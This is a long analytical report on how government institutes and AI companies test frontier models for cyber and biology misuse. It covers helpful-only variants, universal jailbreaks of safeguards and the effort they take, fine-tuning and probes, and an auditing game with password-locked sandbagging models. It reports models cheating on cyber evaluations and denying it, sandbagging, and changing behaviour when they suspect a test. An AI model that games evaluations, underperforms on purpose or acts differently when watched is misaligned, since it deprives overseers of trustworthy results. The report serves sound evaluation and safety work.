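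The public record is incomplete on which safeguards were off. AISI did not specify this in its post on Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's card, the company used its classifiers to monitor cyber requests but not to block any, because only vetted partners had the model, so presumably no cyber filter blocked AISI's requests. Whether AISI's copy still had its refusal training is not public. For GPT-5.5, AISI had a checkpoint with reduced refusals and presumably used it for capability tests. The classifiers were probably off as well, given what AISI later wrote about its standard practice.

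This uncertainty affects failures more than successes. If some refusals remained, AISI's figures are too low, and the models are at least as capable as reported.

### Biology without refusals

Some biology studies would be nearly impossible on a protected model. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task with a published solution. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure. The twelve participants using the helpful-only model averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Participants had up to 16 hours, and the ordinary product might have refused their requests for much of that time.

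Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable, and the Mythos group's average was well above that. The group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, which is evidence of uplift, but comparisons between models are less reliable. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, better than the Opus 4.6 group, but had four days instead of three.

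More than a dozen experts also probed the helpful-only model by hand and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, defined as specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

CAISI's published biology result for GPT-5.5 is much shorter. With other US government partners, CAISI tested whether the models could help experts in hypothetical national security scenarios, and found no broad increase in capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. This was a good baseline, because if CAISI had compared a less restricted GPT-5.5 with the ordinary GPT-5, a difference in refusals could have been mistaken for a difference in ability.

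### From capability to risk

A model that completes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network, faces no security staff, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, and the simulation assumes that it already has a way in. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

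In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5, one of the 15 simulated attacks temporarily locks the model out if it triggers too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 16 trials, while the two earlier models tested never did. In runs against real, hardened software that lasted several days, GPT-5.5 found credible flaws in widely used programs, including browsers, but never turned one into a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributes this to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue. Mythos Preview seems to have gone further, since Anthropic reports that it found previously unknown flaws in real software and in many cases built working exploits for them. But in Anthropic's tests on Firefox, the model attacked the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in normal use.

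Attackers also have to stay hidden, and Irregular, which tested GPT-5.5 separately, saw weaknesses in the model's ability to do so. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The gap between test performance and real-world harm is even wider in biology. Anthropic stresses that someone with a protocol that earned a perfect score would still have to do the laboratory work, which is difficult for experts.

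Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) tried to cheat in some cyber tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model captured a flag before counting it as proof of hacking skill. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge, no published result has included successful cheating.

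Weak elicitation, such as poor tools or too little computing budget, makes a model look less capable than it is, and removing safeguards does not fix this. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as the leading ones once its user supplied more scaffolding, meaning the software and instructions that guide a model through a task. A tester who ran that model with a simple set-up could easily have judged it harmless.

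AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", shows how quickly a failure can expire. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April 2026, and AISI warned against reading much into that, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial part. In May a newer checkpoint of the same model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

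### Do such tests exaggerate the danger?

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and set out the sceptics' argument. Anthropic treated the model as too dangerous for general release, but GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released it to everyone. Citing AISI's results, The Decoder similarly suggested that Anthropic's extra caution was unnecessary, or that a shortage of computing power may have been the real reason for the slow release.

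The argument is fair against anyone who reads a success rate as a forecast of attacks, but it is weaker as a criticism of the tests. The public received GPT-5.5 with refusals, a system that blocks risky answers as they are generated, and account bans, whereas AISI most likely measured a version with much of that removed. A quiet few weeks after launch could mean that the ability matters less than it seemed, that the safeguards worked, or that attackers needed more time. The second explanation is less convincing because AISI found a jailbreak for the cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. A quiet launch is also little evidence about the risk from stolen weights, which is one of the cases the worst-case argument is meant to cover.

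AISI accepts that undefended networks will soon be of little use as tests. In April it said it would build simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response, partly because the existing ones would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

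## How testers judge safeguards when the company shows how they work

A helpful-only model's score doesn't measure how well a product's safeguards hold, so testers also have to attack the protected system. They learn much less from one success there than from one success in a capability test, because determined experts nearly always get through eventually. Testers therefore need to consider how much work the attack took and how much help the system gave them in return.

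### Effort times capability

For a single attacker, the chance of harm is roughly

p(t) × q

where p(t) is the chance of getting past the safeguards with t hours of work, and q is the chance that the model then helps effectively. Tests on helpful-only models estimate q. Safeguard tests estimate p(t), which rises with effort.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of beating a product's safeguards in a week, and the model behind them helps effectively 40% of the time. The chance of harm is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If the company switches to a model that helps effectively 80% of the time and keeps the same safeguards, the chance of harm doubles to 4%. To get back to 2%, the company would have to halve the attacker's chance of getting through. Persistence would raise the risk even more. If the attacker has a fresh 5% chance every week, the chance of getting through within ten weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or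 about 40%, so the chance of harm is about 16% even with the original model.

The formula assumes that attackers work alone. Once somebody publishes a working technique, p rises sharply towards 1 for everyone who reads it, until the company fixes the fault. The value of q also has to account for the fact that a clumsy jailbreak can make the model's answers worse.

OpenAI measured that second effect in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026. The company used computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced performance. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, so the filters stopped about seven in eight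 of the successes. That fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though the result covers only one attack that the company already knew about.

On some tasks q is now close to 1. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. For an attacker with a task like that, success depends almost entirely on p(t).

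Testers focus on universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past the safeguards on nearly every harmful request in a domain. OpenAI says this is because serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. On a deliberately difficult test set, GPT-5.6's monitors missed about a fifth of the high-risk cyber outputs. If the misses were independent, the chance that the monitors would miss ten such outputs in a row would be about one in nine million. With a universal jailbreak the misses aren't independent, because a technique that gets one output past the monitors will probably work on the next.

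### What the companies supplied

The September 2025 posts from OpenAI and Anthropic also list what government testers received for work on safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. AISI and CAISI had tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around models such as Claude Opus 4. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls this depth of access "necessary" and mentions non-public tools and safeguard details in particular.

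| What testers received | From | Question it lets them answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard prototypes, before launch | Both | Did a repair close a whole class of failures, or only the reported example? |
| Helpful-only variants | Both | Is a jailbroken answer as good as the model's best? |
| Versions with some protections off | Both | Did the model or a filter stop the request? |
| Internal policy guidance | Both | Was the system supposed to block this request at all? |
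| The safety monitor's reasoning trace | OpenAI | Why did the monitor let something through? |
| Live classifier scores | Anthropic | How close did an attempt come to success? |
| Safeguard designs and known weaknesses | Anthropic; OpenAI also shared design details | Where are undiscovered faults most likely? |
| Exemption from account bans | OpenAI | How well do the filters hold with no limit on attempts? |

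A customer can't investigate a refusal further, but a tester who can switch off individual layers of safeguards can resend the request with the output filter disabled. If a harmful answer now appears, only that filter was blocking it. If the request is still refused, the tester checks the input filter and then the model. This process can reveal large differences between two products with identical refusal rates, since one may have three layers that each stop the request and the other only one.

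A tester who sees the classifier's score drop from one attempt to the next knows which change helped, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that an attempt failed. Live scores therefore make the search for a way past the safeguard much faster, which also makes the tester's times hard to compare with an outsider's.

The prototypes let testers check repairs. AISI would attack a version, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. Trying variations on an old attack shows whether the company fixed the underlying weakness. A tester who gets only one session with one version can't check whether the faults they report were fixed.

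AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product's engineering and enforcement and to further training of the classifiers. AISI also found faults in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without any moderation. Testing the model alone would not have found these faults. Government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards before and after release. Anthropic patched several of them individually, but it restructured the safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because the same flaw would have allowed a whole family of attacks.

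CAISI's best-known finding came from testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version. It found two conventional security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

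Nearly all the detail comes from the two companies, which had an interest in presenting the partnership as productive. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements, then refers readers to the companies' own posts. Neither post reports a measured rate for the whole system before and after the work. The closest evidence is AISI's judgement, which OpenAI relayed, that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

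### GPT-5.5 and the version that could not be checked

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI attacked the model's cyber safeguards. After six hours of expert work, AISI had a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that AISI therefore could not verify whether the final set-up worked.

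AISI's result is therefore strong evidence about a version that OpenAI later changed. It doesn't show that the public could break GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and it can't count as a government check of the repair. More skill would not have helped AISI, because it didn't have the version it needed to test.

OpenAI also reports that the final version of its safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak that separate outside testers had found. This is reassuring about those jailbreaks, but AISI's was a different one. AISI could presumably have tried its technique on the public product after launch. If the attempt had failed, though, it would have been hard to tell whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness, the account had been restricted, or an unrelated filter had stepped in.

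OpenAI's choices also affected the positive finding. The company supplied the queries, so "universal" here means the technique worked on every query in its list. If the list had omitted a type of request that the safeguards handled unusually well or badly, AISI's result would not reflect it.

In September 2026, AISI was studying whether a monitor could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. On long simulated cyberattacks, the interface did not return up to 80% of the reasoning summaries. AISI also could not complete its tests on agent tasks and made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall, according to OpenAI.

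### How long a universal jailbreak takes

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). For biological misuse, however, the effort required rose between two models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes of expert time to jailbreak, using a technique that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The two attacks were about equally effective, with the models complying with 98% and 89% of requests.

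The gains were very uneven, as AISI's other comparisons show.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

A company's overall reputation for safety is therefore a poor guide to a particular risk. AISI also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability explaining about 10% of the variation. Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at AISI, attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment by companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he also calls expert time a "pretty rough" measure and points out that his own team keeps getting better at attacking.

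These figures are rough partly because each describes one search. If experts find jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate, a single discovery after six hours is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average time of anything from under two hours to more than 200. The fortyfold gap is stronger evidence. If the two models were equally hard to break, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur about once in 43 comparisons, and a tenfold gap about once in 11. The assumption of random discovery is crude, since the 10-minute attack was already known, but it gives some idea of how little a few minutes or hours can establish.

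Newer results are mixed. GPT-5.5's six hours suggest that cyber safeguards, which had lagged behind those for biology, had reached the 2025 biology figure. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Anthropic said in June 2026 that testers had spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

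OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, but the figure covers only the company's set of tests, and a real attacker would look for something outside that set. The figure also can't be converted into the hours of expert work needed to jailbreak the model.

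### What a bypass proves

Developers can fairly object to reading AISI's times as forecasts, because its testers see the monitor's reasoning and the classifier's verdicts, know the policy's exact wording and can make as many failed attempts as they like. OpenAI said in 2025 that real attackers lack these advantages, and that malicious users would have much more trouble reaching some of the failures AISI had found. By the end of that work, developing a universal attack set off so many moderation flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned before the attack was finished.

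The other interpretation is that testers with privileged access stand in for attackers who have more time. The weakness exists whether or not anybody can see the classifier's scores, which only make it faster to find. AISI's small team has a launch date to meet, while the public includes many people with no deadline. If inside information makes the search 20 times faster, six hours of AISI's work corresponds to 120 hours of an outsider's, or three working weeks. Many criminals and any hostile state could spend that long searching.

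Nobody has published a measurement of how much faster testers can bypass a safeguard when the company shows them how it works. A company could estimate this by having two comparable teams attack the same version, one with the extra information and one without, and repeating the test often enough to average out luck. Until then, a fast bypass by testers with the extra information is good evidence that a weakness exists and needs repair, but weak evidence about how soon an outsider would find it. If these testers fail, the result is more informative than the same failure by outsiders, because they knew more about the safeguard.

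Account bans also protect less than OpenAI's argument implies. They hinder the person developing a technique, who will probably fail many times before it works. Someone who receives the finished technique may need only a few attempts and could trigger far fewer flags. One patient developer with disposable accounts could therefore supply many others. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the company notices the technique and blocks it.

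### The June 2026 suspension

The disagreement began to have practical consequences on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government ordered the company to block every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

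The government has said little publicly about the order. Fortune (2026) reports that it arose from fears that users could get around the models' guardrails. Two weeks later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that work with Anthropic on the risks had "yielded significant progress" and approved the release of Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. A department spokesman said the aim was to keep American leadership in AI while protecting security. None of this explains how serious officials thought the bypass was, or what they feared it might lead to.

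Anthropic's account is much fuller, but it comes from the company whose product was off the market. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

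If that is right, the bypass raised p for a task on which Fable gave an attacker no extra help. Anthropic said the Amazon finding fell within its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. A stricter product will tend to have more bypasses of this sort because it blocks more harmless requests, so counting bypasses regardless of what they unlocked would penalise a company for caution.

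The government had some reason for concern. Amazon's researchers found a gap within days of release, after thousands of hours of testing in which US officials and AISI had taken part. A narrow bypass can lead to a broader one, and no one could know on June 12 whether this one would. Mythos-level hacking ability makes q high, so a mistake about p would have had serious consequences. But these are reasons for urgent testing, and perhaps a short pause, more than for an order without a stated technical basis. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticises the episode as improvised and argues for a more stable regulatory system.

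The treatment of other models makes the threshold harder to understand. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which is a worse failure than a narrow jailbreak. OpenAI changed the safeguards and released the model that April. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, whose cyber safeguards AISI had broken in every round of testing.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the suspension. MeriTalk attributes the decision to the stronger safeguards and Anthropic's promise of closer cooperation. The 99% figure covers only one technique,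 but access to successive versions lets CAISI investigate whether the new classifier also stops related ones. Anthropic promised to supply new safeguards for independent testing.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools gets a 0 without further scoring, and Anthropic would presumably give Amazon's finding that rating. A government can check such a rating by running the other models itself.

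The draft deals less well with discoveries by testers with privileged access. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily others could obtain it, so a jailbreak that AISI reported to a company in confidence could score zero on that measure even if an outsider was a week away from finding it. Reviewers may raise the final level at their discretion, but to do so sensibly they would need an estimate of how much the testers' access had sped up the search.

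## What fine-tuning, reasoning traces and model weights add

A model can score below its real ability even after the company has removed every safeguard. One cause is weak elicitation, where the test doesn't draw out everything the model can do. UK AISI, for example, has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable agents appear. Another cause is sandbagging, where the model performs worse on a test than it could. In both cases, the tester records the same failed attempt as when a model lacks the ability.

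*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways sandbagging could arise, not all of which require a scheming model. A model might work out that it is being tested and hold back, or a dishonest developer might train it to fool evaluators. A company could also cause sandbagging by accident. It may only suppress a dangerous ability it tried to delete, or it may train away open refusals and end up with a model that gives poor answers instead. The last possibility is awkward for government testers because making a helpful-only model could itself cause hidden underperformance.

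### Reasoning traces and output probabilities

The easiest place to look for an explanation of a low score is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. If the model writes that a question looks like a weapons test and that a wrong answer would be safer, the tester knows why it scored low. Reading the trace doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Editing the trace can provide stronger evidence than reading it. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed reasoning in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The rate moved in the expected direction both times, so the suspicion probably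 affected the behaviour rather than just appearing alongside it. The experiment measured conduct rather than ability, but a tester could use the same method on a hacking task by deleting the model's remark about a test, letting it continue, and seeing whether its score rises.

Reasoning traces are useful only if the model writes down its reasons. Taylor and colleagues trained models to underperform without reasoning about it, and reading the models' transcripts didn't reliably expose the underperformance. GPT-6 Astra's traces also reveal less than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

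Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives each possible next piece of text, help testers estimate how often a model succeeds when success is rare. Suppose the solution to a task is one command made up of 20 pieces of text, and the model gives each correct piece a 70% chance. It then has a 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, chance of writing the whole command. A tester who samples 300 answers has only about a 21% chance of seeing the command at least once. With log-probabilities, the tester can run the correct command through the model, add up the 20 logarithms and convert the sum to the 0.08% probability. Charnock and colleagues value this access because it replaces some of the sampling with a direct estimate.

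The method works best when the tester knows exactly what a correct answer looks like. Programmers can write the same exploit in many ways, so the probability of one version is only a lower bound on the probability of success. Sandbagging can also distort the probabilities. Taylor and colleagues trained one of their models to copy the full output probabilities of a weaker model.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains the model further on the tester's data, using gradients to reduce its errors a little at each step. If the model improves a lot after only a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already.

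Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared this approach with clever prompting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They then applied eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge, and saved the model at eight stages of each. Adding one public model gave them 65 models in total. They attacked each with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

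The unlearning method with the best overall rating cut the score to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that altered the model raised the score to 66%.

Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 examples restored more than 25 percentage points. One method, TAR, resisted nearly all the fine-tuning, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had difficulty writing fluently. *TamperBench* (2026), a later toolkit for this kind of testing, therefore measures a model's general usefulness after tampering as well as its harmfulness.

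Fine-tuning also helps with a problem in every test of prompts: somebody may later find a better prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack known only to the team members from AISI, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuned score is therefore a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might get out of a model, though the five exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 models came from the same small Llama model, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out a real-world attack.

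Sixteen steps of fine-tuning can hardly teach a model a whole field of biology, so they probably revealed what it already knew. Fine-tuning is much more likely to teach the model something new when a tester trains it for thousands of steps on material it has never seen.

### Activations and gradients

A tester who can read a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network, can build a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a pattern in the activations. To build one for deception, researchers have the model play an honest character and then a dishonest one, record the activations each time, and train the probe to tell them apart. They then run the probe while the model takes a test. A tester who can also change the activations can steer the model by strengthening or weakening a pattern, then see how the model's behaviour changes.

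Gradients have uses besides fine-tuning. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) suggest that unusual gradient patterns could reveal a backdoor even to an evaluator who never sees the training code. Backdoors are very hard to find with prompts alone.

### AISI's sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues ran a contest to find out which of these methods catch a sandbagging model. A team of three or four people built five models and chose the tests. A second team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the first team had built the models.

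Two of the five models were sandbaggers, which the builders made by training Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the builders could prove that the models still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges that involved tools. Oak's password was a change in the indentation of the tool descriptions from four spaces to two.

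The other three models were harmless, but the builders had made them confusing. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked bigger than it was.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, but could not train the models. They classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew got a 95% probability of sandbagging, largely because the auditors expected a model of its apparent size to do better. (The rules rewarded confident verdicts, so the percentages probably exaggerate how sure they were.)

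In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned models on one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors correctly changed their verdict. Their total rose to only two out of five, though, because they wrongly cleared Oak, which they had correctly accused before, after training it on other subjects didn't improve its hacking. They ran out of time before they could train it on a hacking task.

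After the game, the researchers reviewed all ten methods, including some that the auditors had not tried.

| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Prompts and answers | Missed Cedar and raised suspicion of harmless models |
| Prompting for better performance | Prompts and answers | Gains varied widely and didn't separate the two groups |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Control of the raw prompt format | Unreliable |
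| Probes for deception | Activations | Pointed to Cedar, but double negatives set them off |
| Probes for sandbagging | Activations | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights | Weights | Small gains, including in models that weren't sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into readable features | Activations and a separately trained tool | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have changed the result |
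| Training on the tested task | Fine-tuning | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, with some false alarms |
| Training on a different task | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training against refusals | Fine-tuning | No gain |

The totals are weak evidence on their own. Someone tossing a coin for each of the five models would get one or none right about 19% of the time. The individual failures are more informative, especially the false alarms. A single demonstration raised the science score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 percentage points, so the auditors kept suspecting it. On tic-tac-toe, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves.

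Evaluators who correctly accused Oak could still have overestimated the problem. Training on one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so some of the gain from training must have been ordinary improvement unrelated to the planted behaviour.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. This suits misuse testing. A government testing whether a model can write an exploit doesn't need to know whether a low score came from sandbagging or from poor elicitation, because a little training can correct both. But the tester needs permission to fine-tune the model and a correct solution to train it on. Capture-the-flag challenges have known solutions, but an open-ended research project may not. The tester could instead reward the model for good attempts, but this fails if the model never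 makes one.

Training the models not to refuse failed to restore their hidden abilities, which matters for much of the testing described so far. Their refusal rates dropped almost to zero, but their scores on most tests got worse. Earlier studies had restored hidden abilities this way, often with training examples much closer to the test questions. A model that never refuses can evidently still sandbag, so testing a helpful-only version doesn't rule out sandbagging.

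Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to deal with than in these tests. In a practice round against cruder models, the auditors identified one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts alone and made no false accusations. A model that had to reason in order to underperform might leave traces that Cedar did not. But a password lock may be easier to remove than a habit that serves the model's own goals, and a model with such a habit could behave well during training and hold back elsewhere. Both sandbaggers also came from the same Llama model.

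The contest followed a 2025 game at Anthropic, in which auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Anthropic's game included no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so AISI's version added them. A method that finds every planted fault is of limited use to a government if it also flags harmless models, because a false alarm could delay a release and make the next warning less credible.

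### Models that suspect a test

Sandbagging has become a more practical worry as models have got better at recognising tests. Apollo Research lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that speculated in their reasoning about being tested. A model with tools can also search its environment for evidence of a test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

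A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always appear in its reasoning trace. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken test awareness in the model's activations at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned it at a rate of 0.8%. With another tool, which translates activations into words, Anthropic found signs of test awareness 16% of the time when a model had never mentioned it. The figures may not come from comparable tests, and nobody has an independent record of what a model suspected to check either of them against.

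Apollo argues that outside evaluators need much deeper access, including raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and activations as standard. It also wants them to have access to steering. Anthropic used steering to weaken the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour then became more common. Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to run the same experiment. It also says they should get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

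The parity rule is Apollo's most persuasive proposal. If a company uses steering to support a claim about its model, an outsider who can't use steering can't check it. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, though, since it carries out such evaluations itself.

Apollo's broader claim, that test awareness materially affects the results of any evaluation done with black-box access, goes too far for misuse testing. Apollo is mainly concerned with loss of control, where the evidence is often that a model behaved well, and a model might behave well only because the situation looks like a test. In misuse testing, a working exploit is evidence of capability whether or not the model was aware of the test. Test awareness does cast doubt on failures and refusals, and it could also make a model look too willing to help if the model attacks a target only because the target appears to be fake.

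Activations may be less trustworthy than Apollo suggests. It argues that training can suppress a signal in the activations less easily than one in the model's answers. That may be true of ordinary safety training, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade detectors that read activations. AISI's game prohibited such training, but the builders still misled the probes with double negatives. The auditors had a probe that correctly pointed to Cedar, but they didn't trust it enough to act on it. In AuditBench, the best tool for finding hidden behaviours used only text. For now, a warning from a probe is a good reason to fine-tune the model on the task in question, but isn't enough to support a verdict by itself.

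The evidence for fine-tuning is much stronger. It restored suppressed knowledge in Che and colleagues' models and full performance in both of AISI's sandbagging models. If a company will grant only one kind of access beyond a helpful-only model and its reasoning traces, a government that tests for misuse should probably ask for fine-tuning.

### Models anyone can download

Governments don't have to ask the developer for this kind of access to an open-weight model. Once a company publishes the weights, a tester can fine-tune them, read the activations and run as many attempts as the budget allows, without showing the company the test questions. CAISI had evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

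CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, too early to benefit from any of this. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the two institutes had to test a hosted version. According to NIST, the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

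| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that ran arbitrary code, out of 41 tasks | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit. The most serious outcome is running arbitrary code, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks. If those tasks are representative, this result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

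Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts. Two of the leading closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. CAISI and AISI had switched off the US models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, so refusals probably explain little of the gap. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

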